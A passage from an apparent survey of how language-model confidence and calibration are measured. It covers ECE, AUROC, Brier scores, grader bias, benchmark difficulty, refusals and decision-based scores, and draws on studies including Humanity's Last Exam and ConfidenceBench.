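| Combining token probabilities | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| ECE estimator | 0.005–0.027 | 0.004–0.010 | – | – |

The grading rule greatly affects the comparison between stated and token confidence in one context and barely affects it in the other, because ECE measures distance from accuracy. Exact match lowered average accuracy from 49% under the lenient rule to 39%. Suppose a model always states 86% confidence and its token confidence in the bare context is always 15%. Under the lenient rule, the ECEs are nearly tied, at 0.37 for stated confidence and 0.34 for token confidence. Under exact match they are 0.47 and 0.24, so token confidence looks far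 better, although neither signal has changed. If the token confidence is instead 73%, as in the "Guess:" context, both signals are above the accuracy, so exact match raises both ECEs by 0.10 and the difference between them stays at 0.13.

AUROC has no such reference level. The stricter rule moves some answers from the right group to the wrong group. If their confidence resembles that of the answers still marked right, both AUROCs move slightly towards 0.5. With these accuracies, an AUROC of 0.70 would fall to about 0.67 and one of 0.57 to about 0.56, so the higher AUROC would remain higher.

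### The response scale

Researchers usually ask for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 without testing whether the choice of scale matters. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA and found that the models used very little of the scale. Each model's three most common ratings, mostly round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, accounted for 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100, and 79% of those were right.

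Dai and Wang then repeated the test with other scales. The models answered the questions again for each scale, so the answers were not strictly fixed, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. A 0–20 scale lowered the average ECE of the six models from 0.13 to 0.10. It also raised average meta-d′ from 1.51 to 1.59, with a seventh model included. A scale from 60 to 100, on which 60 meant no confidence, made the ratings less informative because the models kept them near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. GPT-5.2's meta-d′, for example, fell from 1.84 to 1.38.

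These results show clearly that the scale affects the score. The evidence that a 0–20 scale brings out better self-judgement is weaker. Most of the gain in ECE seems to depend on the choice of bins. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equal-mass bins, and LLaMA-4-Maverick showed the same pattern. Dai and Wang also calculate meta-d′ in an unusual way, splitting the ratings at a single cut-off and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers above it. This is closer to the type 2 d′ used to test ESMA, and a popular rating may fall just above the cut-off on one scale and just below it on another. Their M-ratio has the same flaw as the one that Cacioli withdrew.

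Clustered ratings can also change the result of a comparison even when both the answers and the confidence scores stay fixed. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, scored five confidence methods by the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. This curve plots accuracy on the remaining answers as a user rejects more of the least confident ones. By convention, accuracy counts as 100% once the user has rejected every answer. When a method produces only a few distinct confidence values, the curve has few measured points, and the researcher must decide how to join them.

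A constant forecaster gives every answer the same confidence, so a user can only keep all its answers or reject them all. If it is right 60% of the time, keeping them all gives 60% accuracy, and rejecting them all counts as 100%. A straight line between those two points gives an area of 0.80, as if the user could gain accuracy gradually. A step that stays at 60% until the end gives 0.60, which is what the user can actually achieve. In the tests with Qwen3-32B, agreement between four sampled answers ranked first of the five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683. Token confidence, which takes many different values, scored 0.723 both ways.

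### When the grader and the confidence share a bias

AUROC was robust to Kim and Kang's change of grading rule, but it can fail badly when the grader's mistakes and the confidence scores depend on the same thing. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish these mistakes from random ones in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*.

Let A be the true AUROC, p the share of answers graded right that really are right, and q the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. Each comparison takes one answer from each group. With probability pq both grades are correct, and the answer graded right has the higher confidence with probability A. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q) both grades are mistaken, so this probability becomes 1 − A. Otherwise the two answers are really both right or both wrong, and it is ½. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to confidence,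 the cases add up to

Measured AUROC = ½ + (p + q − 1)(A − ½)

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.80, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.725. Every confidence method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of methods stays correct as long as p + q is above 1.

Now suppose the confidence depends only on length. A model gives 50 short answers with 80% confidence and 50 long ones with 60%, and it gets 30 right in each group. The confidence doesn't help find errors, so the true AUROC is 0.5. But if the grader wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.65, because most of the answers graded wrong are long and have low confidence. If the long answers had the higher confidence instead, the measured AUROC would fall below 0.5.

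Both biases are common. Some studies measure confidence as the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, so nine tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give only 0.39. Many graders measure how many words the reply shares with the reference answer. One popular score, ROUGE-L F1, combines the share of the reference that appears in the reply with the share of the reply that appears in the reference. If the reference is "Yorkshire", the reply "Yorkshire" scores 1, but "Henry I was born in the county of Yorkshire" scores 0.2. A researcher who counts only scores above 0.5 as correct would reject the longer reply. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that moving this threshold can also change the ranking of confidence methods.

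Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, on four models and four question-answering datasets. They also tested answer length as a confidence score. Length did about as well as real confidence methods under the graders based on shared words or on similarity of meaning vectors, but came last when another language model did the grading. Four people then judged each of 450 answers. The language-model graders agreed with them most, and the grades these models gave did not depend on length.

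Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using language models as graders, after checking them against human judgements on the task at hand. Such a grader can share other biases with the model it grades. If one model supplies both the confidence and the grades, it may assign high confidence to its own wrong answers and also grade them as correct, which makes the measured AUROC too high. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the grader and the model it graded came from the same developer, so they may share some biases, but the grader agreed closely with people on TriviaQA, which suggests that the effect there was small.

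### Long answers with a known solution

Grading is harder still when the answer is a long text with some parts right and others wrong. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid using a judge by choosing tasks with exactly one correct output, which a program computes in advance. The six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of code and writing the complement of a DNA sequence. The program marks each element of the output right or wrong, so researchers can compare the model's confidence in that element with a definite grade.

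The experiments covered more than 50 models. For many, AUROC within a single response was between 0.45 and 0.7, little better than chance. Token-based scores did better when the unit was a whole line, such as a row of a matrix. AUROC also depends on which pairs of elements are compared. If researchers pool elements from all the responses, a model can get a high AUROC by being more confident on easy problems, even if it can't find the errors in any one response.

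Exact grades can still be unfair. The program matches elements by position, so if a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, every later letter is out of place. High confidence in one of those letters may then be justified even though the program marks it wrong. This could explain part of the weak AUROC for single elements, and Amit and colleagues report that aligning the sequences before grading changes the results on some tasks.

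In the comparison of reasoning models with otherwise identical ordinary ones, reasoning improved the share of correct elements by 78% and ECE by 61%, in relative terms, but worsened AUROC by 23%. A statistical analysis separated the effect of better accuracy on ECE from any other effect of reasoning. Accuracy accounted for the whole improvement, and reasoning had no significant further effect. This matters for training studies because reporting only ECE would make the change look like better calibration, even though the confidence had become less useful for finding errors. A likely cause is that a reasoning model works out the answer in its reasoning and then copies it out, which gives almost every token a high probability. The remaining errors may also be harder to detect, as in Cacioli's comparison of weak and strong models.

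ECE also changed with position in the output. When confidence was measured by average token probability without recalibration, ECE was about 0.2 near the start and above 0.5 near the end. An intervention that made a model stop earlier could therefore lower its average ECE without improving its calibration in any part of the text.

### When training changes the answers

Training often makes answers shorter or teaches a fixed format, and then the measurement changes along with the model. Take a model that gets 60% of questions right, always states confidence close to 80%, and has a true AUROC of 0.70. Before training it writes full sentences, and the grader wrongly rejects 30% of its right answers, regardless of confidence. After training it writes only the answer, and the grader makes no mistakes. Nothing else has changed, but all three scores improve:

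| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 42% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Measured AUROC | 0.64 | 0.70 |

If the confidence also depends on length, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low. In the earlier example with short and long answers, the false AUROC of 0.65 would drop to 0.5 once every answer was short, and the training would appear to have done harm. Steady measured accuracy suggests but doesn't prove that the grading errors haven't changed, because a real loss of accuracy can cancel out a fall in wrongly rejected answers. A human check of the grades would have to cover answers from both before and after training.

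Token confidence is especially sensitive to format. In Kim and Kang's tests, replacing the plain question with a request for a short guess raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.72 without any training. Steyvers and colleagues achieved the same average gain in AUROC, 0.17, by training models to state their confidence, although they measured a different signal. A model that had only learned to answer plain questions briefly might show a similar rise in the AUROC of its token confidence.

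A recalibration curve fitted in one format does not remove the problem in another. When Kim and Kang fitted an isotonic curve in the "Guess:" context and applied it in the bare context, the average Brier score was about 0.32, compared with 0.20 for a curve fitted in the bare context. A forecaster that always gives the model's actual accuracy as its confidence never scores worse than 0.25.

Format also determines which answers are scored. When Kim and Kang asked for a percentage and kept only replies with the required label, they lost 74% of Llama-3-8B's usable replies. If the model were trained to include the label, nearly all of its usable replies would be kept, so the scores before and after training would cover different sets of questions.

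Researchers can hold the answers fixed by showing the trained model the untrained model's answers and asking only for its confidence. This works reasonably well when a model rates its own words: Kim and Kang found that showing models their own answers changed average confidence by at most 0.022. But wording affects confidence when the answer comes from elsewhere. On TriviaQA questions whose main reference answer differed from the first accepted alternative, the models stated 0.15 more confidence in the main answer, although both were correct. Across all the datasets, they stated only 0.06 more confidence in the reference answer than in another model's wrong answer. A trained model might therefore rate the old answers lower because it would now phrase them differently. If the trained and untrained models each rated both sets of answers, researchers could see how much of the change came from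 the wording.

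## How the choice of benchmark changes the result

A model's accuracy on the test questions limits how much an intervention can improve its calibration. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.05 on an easy benchmark where it gets 90% of the questions right, and 0.55 on a hard one where it gets 40% right. Teaching it to state its actual accuracy as its confidence can therefore lower its ECE by 0.05 on the easy benchmark or 0.55 on the hard one, which is eleven times as much for the same fix. The improvement in the Brier score is 121 times as large on the hard benchmark, because the fix removes the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

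### Headroom in published results

Steyvers and colleagues' data allow a check of this arithmetic. When a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE gives the average confidence. The table shows Steyvers and colleagues' results for the version of GPT-4.1-mini that they trained on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA together:

| Test set | Accuracy before | ECE before | Accuracy + ECE | ECE after | Fall in ECE |
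|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

Before training, the model's average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96 on every test, so nearly all of the variation in its starting ECE came from accuracy. After training, ECE fell more on tests where accuracy had been lower. This was partly because those tests had more error to remove, and partly because the three hardest were also the ones the model trained on. The three new tests followed the same pattern. ECE fell by 81% to 93% on the training datasets, 39% on LegalBench and 22% on MetaMedQA, but rose on TruthfulQA, where the model had been only slightly overconfident.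 It also rose on TruthfulQA for Llama-3.1-70B, probably because training on hard questions had taught both models to lower their confidence too much for an easy test.

On GSM8K, the whole-number answer format left the model no room to reason, and filtering made the test even harder. The model's most common answer was right for 46% of questions in the full collection but only 23% in the filtered test set. If the model had been allowed to reason and had got 90% right at the same stated confidence, its ECE would have started at about 0.06, so no training method could have lowered it by more than about 0.06. On TriviaQA, the most common answer was right for 84% of questions in the full collection and 56% in the filtered set. With unfiltered questions, the starting ECE would probably have been about 0.1 instead of 0.4.

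The effect of recalibration also depends on the benchmark. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to the token confidence of 11 models. Average ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.28 on PopQA but rose from 0.08 to 0.10 on SciQ, where there was little calibration error to remove.

Some current models still state near-certainty in almost every answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the questions. A method that corrected overconfidence would therefore show a much larger gain on GPT-5.6 Sol than on Fable 5 on the same questions.

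### The spread of difficulty

AUROC ignores the overall level of confidence, but it depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a model knows its chance of success on every question and states it, but has no idea whether a particular answer is right. If D is the average difference in the chance of success between two random questions, and a is the overall accuracy, then

AUROC = ½ + D / [4a(1 − a)]

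When the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, D is 1/3 and AUROC is 0.83, which matches a simulation by Xia and colleagues. When the chances range only from 40% to 60%, AUROC is 0.57. Mixing easy and hard questions can therefore make a model look much better at judging its answers. This may be why token confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 on PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, but only 0.68 on SciQ.

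Very hard tests can produce extreme calibration errors. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its probability of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine. Its ECE was 0.51 and its Brier score was 0.351, whereas always forecasting the actual success rate would have given a Brier score of 0.093. The AUROC of 0.71 suggests its estimates still ranked the conjectures usefully, although with only nine successes the margin of error is about ±0.2.

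Benchmarks also differ in how many answers they collect per question. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish confidence in one response from confidence in the model's ability to answer the question, and they measure that ability over many responses. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts and states 60% confidence. Its average Brier score is 0.24 when graded on single responses and 0 when graded against its true success rate. Yang and colleagues prove that the two scores differ by the average variance in correctness. If that variance is 0.20, an intervention that lowers the single-response score from 0.34 to 0.24 lowers the other from 0.14 to 0.04. Both scores fall by 0.10, but a paper could report this as a 29% or a 71% improvement.

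### Multiple choice and open answers

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions make self-judgement look worse. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and guesses the rest at random. It can tell perfectly which are which, stating 100% confidence when it knows and the true chance of a lucky guess when it doesn't. Its scores depend on the number of options:

| Format | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier skill score |
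|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten options | 55% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Four options | 62.5% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Two options | 75% | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Lucky guesses also limit how much a model's calibration score can improve. A model that guesses every answer and states 95% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.95 on open questions if every guess is wrong, but only 0.45 on two-option questions if half are right. Steyvers and colleagues used a two-option version of TruthfulQA.

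MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions, adds "none of the above" and "I don't know" to four ordinary options. Some of its cases are fictional, and for those "I don't know" is the correct choice. This tests whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but it makes confidence harder to interpret. A model that doesn't know the answer to a real question might choose "I don't know" with 100% confidence, which would be honest but would be scored as a confident error.

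### Unanswerable questions

Unanswerable questions also leave more room for improvement. If they make up a fifth of a test and a model gets 90% of the others right, its overall accuracy is 72% when it answers everything. If it reports 95% confidence on every question, its ECE is 0.23, compared with 0.05 on the answerable questions alone. An intervention could remove most of that error by teaching the model to spot unanswerable questions, without improving its calibration on answerable ones.

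*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details, outdated information or no known answer. It measured whether models declined to answer, so its results are not calibration scores. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. A model may fail such a test even if it detects the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but often don't say so. Newer models may behave differently.

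### Refusals

A model may also decline questions that do have answers, and how a benchmark scores these refusals can change the result. OpenAI created SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, because older trivia sets had become "too easy for today's language models" (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). *HalluLens* (2025) describes SimpleQA's two scores, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts every question and gets half right scores 50% on both. If it attempts only half the questions and gets 80% of those right, it scores 40% on the first and 80% on the second.

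Leaving out refusals can also make calibration seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer and gets 90% right on the easy half of a test and 40% on the hard half. Its ECE is 0.30. If training makes it refuse the hard half, ECE on the remaining answers is 0.05, although the model still assigns 95% confidence whenever it answers.

Errors in the questions and labels also matter. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* after finding wrong labels, near-duplicates and an uneven mix of topics. They report an F1 score that combines SimpleQA's two measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at the time, 55.6, ahead of GPT-5.

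### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created it after leading models approached the maximum score on older tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, asks each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and reports root-mean-square calibration error. This metric squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, so it is never smaller than expected calibration error (ECE) with the same bins.

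*Humanity's Last Exam* selected its questions in a way that made large calibration errors likely. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, a question with an exact answer reached human reviewers only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed this filter. The first models tested got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80%, which is roughly what one would expect from any model that states 90% confidence at that accuracy.

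Such a filter can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is right on 80% of the questions to which it assigns 80% confidence, and the organisers keep only the questions it got wrong, its accuracy on those will be 0% and its confidence still 80%. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make the general point in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model can be calibrated on a whole benchmark and badly miscalibrated on part of it. The effect should be weaker for newer models not used in the filtering, except where they repeat the older models' mistakes.

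A wiki article, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Scale AI's results from February 2026. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error, which gives an upper limit on the model's average confidence and is probably close to it when the model is overconfident throughout:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80 |
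| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89 |

Gemini's calibration error is 33 points lower than Llama's, but its greater accuracy could explain the whole difference. The lower sums for Claude and GPT-5 Pro suggest that these models did state less confidence.

The leading model on Scale Labs' current leaderboard has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next two have almost identical accuracies, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Their accuracies leave them almost the same room for overconfidence, so the difference between their errors is much better evidence about confidence than the long-term fall in calibration error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has an accuracy of 46.1%, but the leaderboard lists no calibration error for it.

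Scale Labs interprets high calibration error combined with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could invent every answer and still have zero calibration error by stating 0% confidence each time. This is correct, but the large calibration errors on HLE do show overconfidence, since the models could have stated lower confidence.

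Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the measured overconfidence. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, cited in the wiki article, suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If so, a model that answered all of those questions correctly with 100% confidence would have a calibration error of at least 30 points. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, which also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use the same version.

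### Questions the model has already seen

If a model's training data included some of the test questions, the test may overstate both its calibration and its discrimination. Suppose a model has memorised 30 of 100 questions and gets 40% of the others right. It states 95% confidence in the memorised answers and 85% in the rest. Its AUROC is 0.76, although its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the questions it hasn't seen. Its ECE is 0.33, compared with 0.45 on the unseen questions alone.

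Humanity's Last Exam removed questions that models could easily answer with a web search and kept a private set of questions to check for overfitting. Private questions are harder to leak, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used 200 private questions with four options each. Fifty questions test spatial reasoning, fifty require precise arithmetic, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The remaining fifty are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated a probability of being right. One volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute per question.

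The researchers ranked the results by Brier score and compared them with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and states 25%. A fairer baseline is each model's own constant forecaster. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, so its constant forecaster scores 0.143. The volunteer got 70.5% right, which gives 0.208. Their Brier scores of 0.103 and 0.105 are almost equal, but the volunteer's skill score is 0.50 and Gemini's is 0.28. The full recalculation, ordered by skill, is:

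| Model or person | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecaster | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
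| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
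| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from a tie for first place among the models to seventh. Claude Opus 4.1 does worse than the 0.1875 baseline but better than its own constant forecaster. There are only 200 questions, so small differences in skill mean little. There was also only one volunteer, who had internet access.

The benchmark's treatment of refusals also affects the comparison between model sizes in the table, where the small GPT-5 Nano seems to judge itself as well as the larger GPT-5 Standard. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse hard questions. But this rule counts every refusal as a perfectly calibrated guess, and most refusals on the word questions were about copyright rather than uncertainty. Nano refused 18.7% of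 the time. Removing the expected contribution of the refusals puts the larger models ahead, with skill scores of about 0.32 for Standard, 0.27 for Mini and 0.22 for Nano.

The mix of categories also contributes to skill. The volunteer got 92% right on spatial reasoning, 88% on arithmetic, 56% on words and 28% on the unknowable questions. Someone who knew only these four percentages and stated the right one for each category would have a skill score of about 0.30. Much of the volunteer's skill could therefore come from recognising the kind of question. The estimate is rough because the category figures average 66%, while the reported overall accuracy is 70.5%.

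### One model, two confidence tests

A model can look well calibrated on one small test and poorly calibrated on another. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) gave eight models several short tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on a set of 24 questions (88 out of 100) and the worst on a set of 12 factual questions (41). On the shorter test, its stated confidence was 100% on eleven questions and 95% on the other, but it answered eight correctly.

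The 47-point gap overstates the effect of the questions, because the scoring differed too. The longer test used a 10-point confidence scale and scored the correlation between confidence and correctness. The shorter one used a 100-point scale and a Brier score, with extra penalties for confidence that barely varies. Flash's Brier score alone would have earned about 67 points, so the penalties probably account for around 26 points of the gap. The grader also rejected one of Flash's answers, a list of Nobel laureates, because it included a middle initial.

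### Coherence between related questions

A model can be well calibrated on average and still give confidence scores that contradict each other. Matta and colleagues tested this with two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born?" The easier version tells the model that the country is Poland and asks only for the capital. The model shouldn't be more confident in its answer to the full question than in its answer to the easier one.

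The main experiment used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and measured confidence as agreement between 16 sampled answers. Confidence was higher for the full question in 31% of cases. With stated confidence, the rate was 4.9%, mainly because the model stated nearly 100% for everything and equal scores can't be in the wrong order. Its stated confidence in different answers to the same question added up to about 600% on average.

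Sampling noise could explain part of the 31%. If a model gave its most common answer 70% of the time on both versions, agreement would still be higher for the full question in about 42% of comparisons based on 16 samples each. Agreement may also be a poor measure of belief, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge. So although the result shows that these scores don't behave like consistent probabilities, we can't tell from it how often the model's underlying judgements conflict.

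Matta and colleagues conclude that common interventions lower calibration error without reducing such contradictions, but their detailed results are more mixed. They didn't report how the 31% changed. In a related test, a model's confidence in its answer to a two-step question should equal the product of its confidence in each step. Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step reduced the average deviation by 41%, from 0.244 to 0.144, and calibration error by 22%. But a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained further on human preferences had a lower calibration error than the original, a 15% larger deviation, and an AUROC of 0.50, down from 0.59.

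### Stability under rewording

Confidence should also stay the same when only the wording changes. Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods with ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared confidence across versions that produced equivalent answers, and scored robustness as one minus the average standard deviation. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA. These changes were mild because the questions stayed the same. When Matta and colleagues reworded the questions, agreement between Qwen's sampled answers shifted by 0.16 on average. Step-by-step reasoning barely reduced this sensitivity to wording in Llama-3-8B, from 0.498 to 0.488.

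A forecaster that always gives the same confidence is perfectly robust, so Xia and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how much confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. The sensitivity of stated confidence was only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. A probe that reads the model's internal state at the end of the question, before there is an answer, had zero sensitivity. It still had an AUROC of 0.82 on PopQA, because recognising hard questions was enough to reach that score.

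The sensitivity score uses the size of the change in confidence but ignores its direction, so a method that gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones could score as well as one that did the opposite. Training could therefore raise sensitivity while making the model worse at recognising its errors, and only a comparison with graded answers would reveal this.

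## Tests of whether confidence guides decisions

A better confidence score may not change decisions. The new score may lead to the same choice as the old one, or the model may ignore its stated confidence when it makes the choice itself. Researchers test the first possibility by applying a fixed rule to the model's confidence, and the second by letting the model choose.

### When to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers some questions and withholds its answer to the rest. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as answers are added in order of confidence, from highest to lowest. The discriminating model from the earlier example has a selective risk of 10% at half coverage, where it gives only its 90%-confidence answers, and 40% at full coverage.

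The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is about 0.19 for the discriminating model, with ties broken at random, and 0.40 for a constant forecaster with the same accuracy. Like AUROC, it depends on the order of the confidence values, not their size, but it also falls when a model simply gets more questions right.

Where to stop on the curve depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and withholding earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

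p − (1 − p)λ

This is positive when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ), so the system should answer only above that threshold. When an error costs 1 point, the threshold is 50%. When it costs 4 points, the threshold is 80%. Applying the rule to the three models from the earlier example, which all get 60 of 100 questions right, gives these totals:

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Original (95% on all) | Rescaled (60% on all) | Discriminating (90% or 30%) |
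|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 80% | −100 | 0 | 25 |

Rescaling removes all of the calibration error, but it changes no decisions at the lower error penalty. At the higher penalty, it raises the score by 100 points, but only because the system now withholds every answer. Better discrimination helps at both penalties, but it would not help if an error lost only a quarter of a point. The threshold would then be 20%, and all three models would answer every question and earn 50 points.

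### A score built on decisions

Most researchers don't know what an error will cost the eventual user. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, therefore average the points over every threshold t from 0 to 1, with an error costing t / (1 − t). An answer with confidence s counts only at thresholds up to s, which gives the behavioral alignment score (BAS) a simple form:

Right answer: s

Wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

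A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.90, a wrong one at 90% loses 1.40, and a wrong one at 99% loses 3.62. If s is the stated confidence and p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. Overstating confidence lowers the expected score more than understating it by the same amount. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 30% lowers the expected score by 0.08 and stating 90% lowers it by 0.25. Either error would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.09.

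The three example models score −0.25, 0.23 and 0.36, so BAS separates the original from the rescaled model, which AUROC can't do, and the rescaled from the discriminating model, which ECE can't do. It can also reverse a ranking. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on SimpleQA and compared BAS with ECE and AURC:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.69 | 0.74 | −1.26 |
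| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 0.83 | 0.89 | −1.63 |
| Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | 0.68 | 0.75 | −2.97 |

Llama 3.3 does better than Mistral Small on ECE and AURC but much worse on BAS, because it gave more of its wrong answers with near-certainty. As with the log score, the size of the BAS gap depends on the cap on stated confidence, which Wu and colleagues set at 99.99%. If the gap between Llama and Mistral Medium came entirely from wrong answers given at 100% confidence instead of 95%, lowering the cap to 99% would shrink it from 1.7 points to about 0.4.

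BAS, like the Brier score, should be compared with the score of a constant forecaster. Recalibration raised Llama's BAS from −2.97 to 0.02, but a forecaster that stated 19.4% confidence for every answer would also score 0.02. Before recalibration, all 12 models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so a user equally likely to have any of the thresholds would have done better to ignore the models.

The Brier score can be derived from decisions, although Wu and colleagues list it as lacking such a derivation. If a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, the answering threshold is still t, and averaging the payoff over all thresholds gives half of RLCR's reward, y − (s − y)². The two scores differ only in how much weight they give to users for whom errors are very serious. Training that improves the Brier score therefore improves decisions on average, provided that someone applies the threshold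 to the model's confidence.

### Models that kept answering

A model that acts as an agent often has to apply the threshold itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and GSM8K. The prompt stated the scoring rule, including a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for errors, but not the threshold. The model had to state its confidence and could abstain for zero points.

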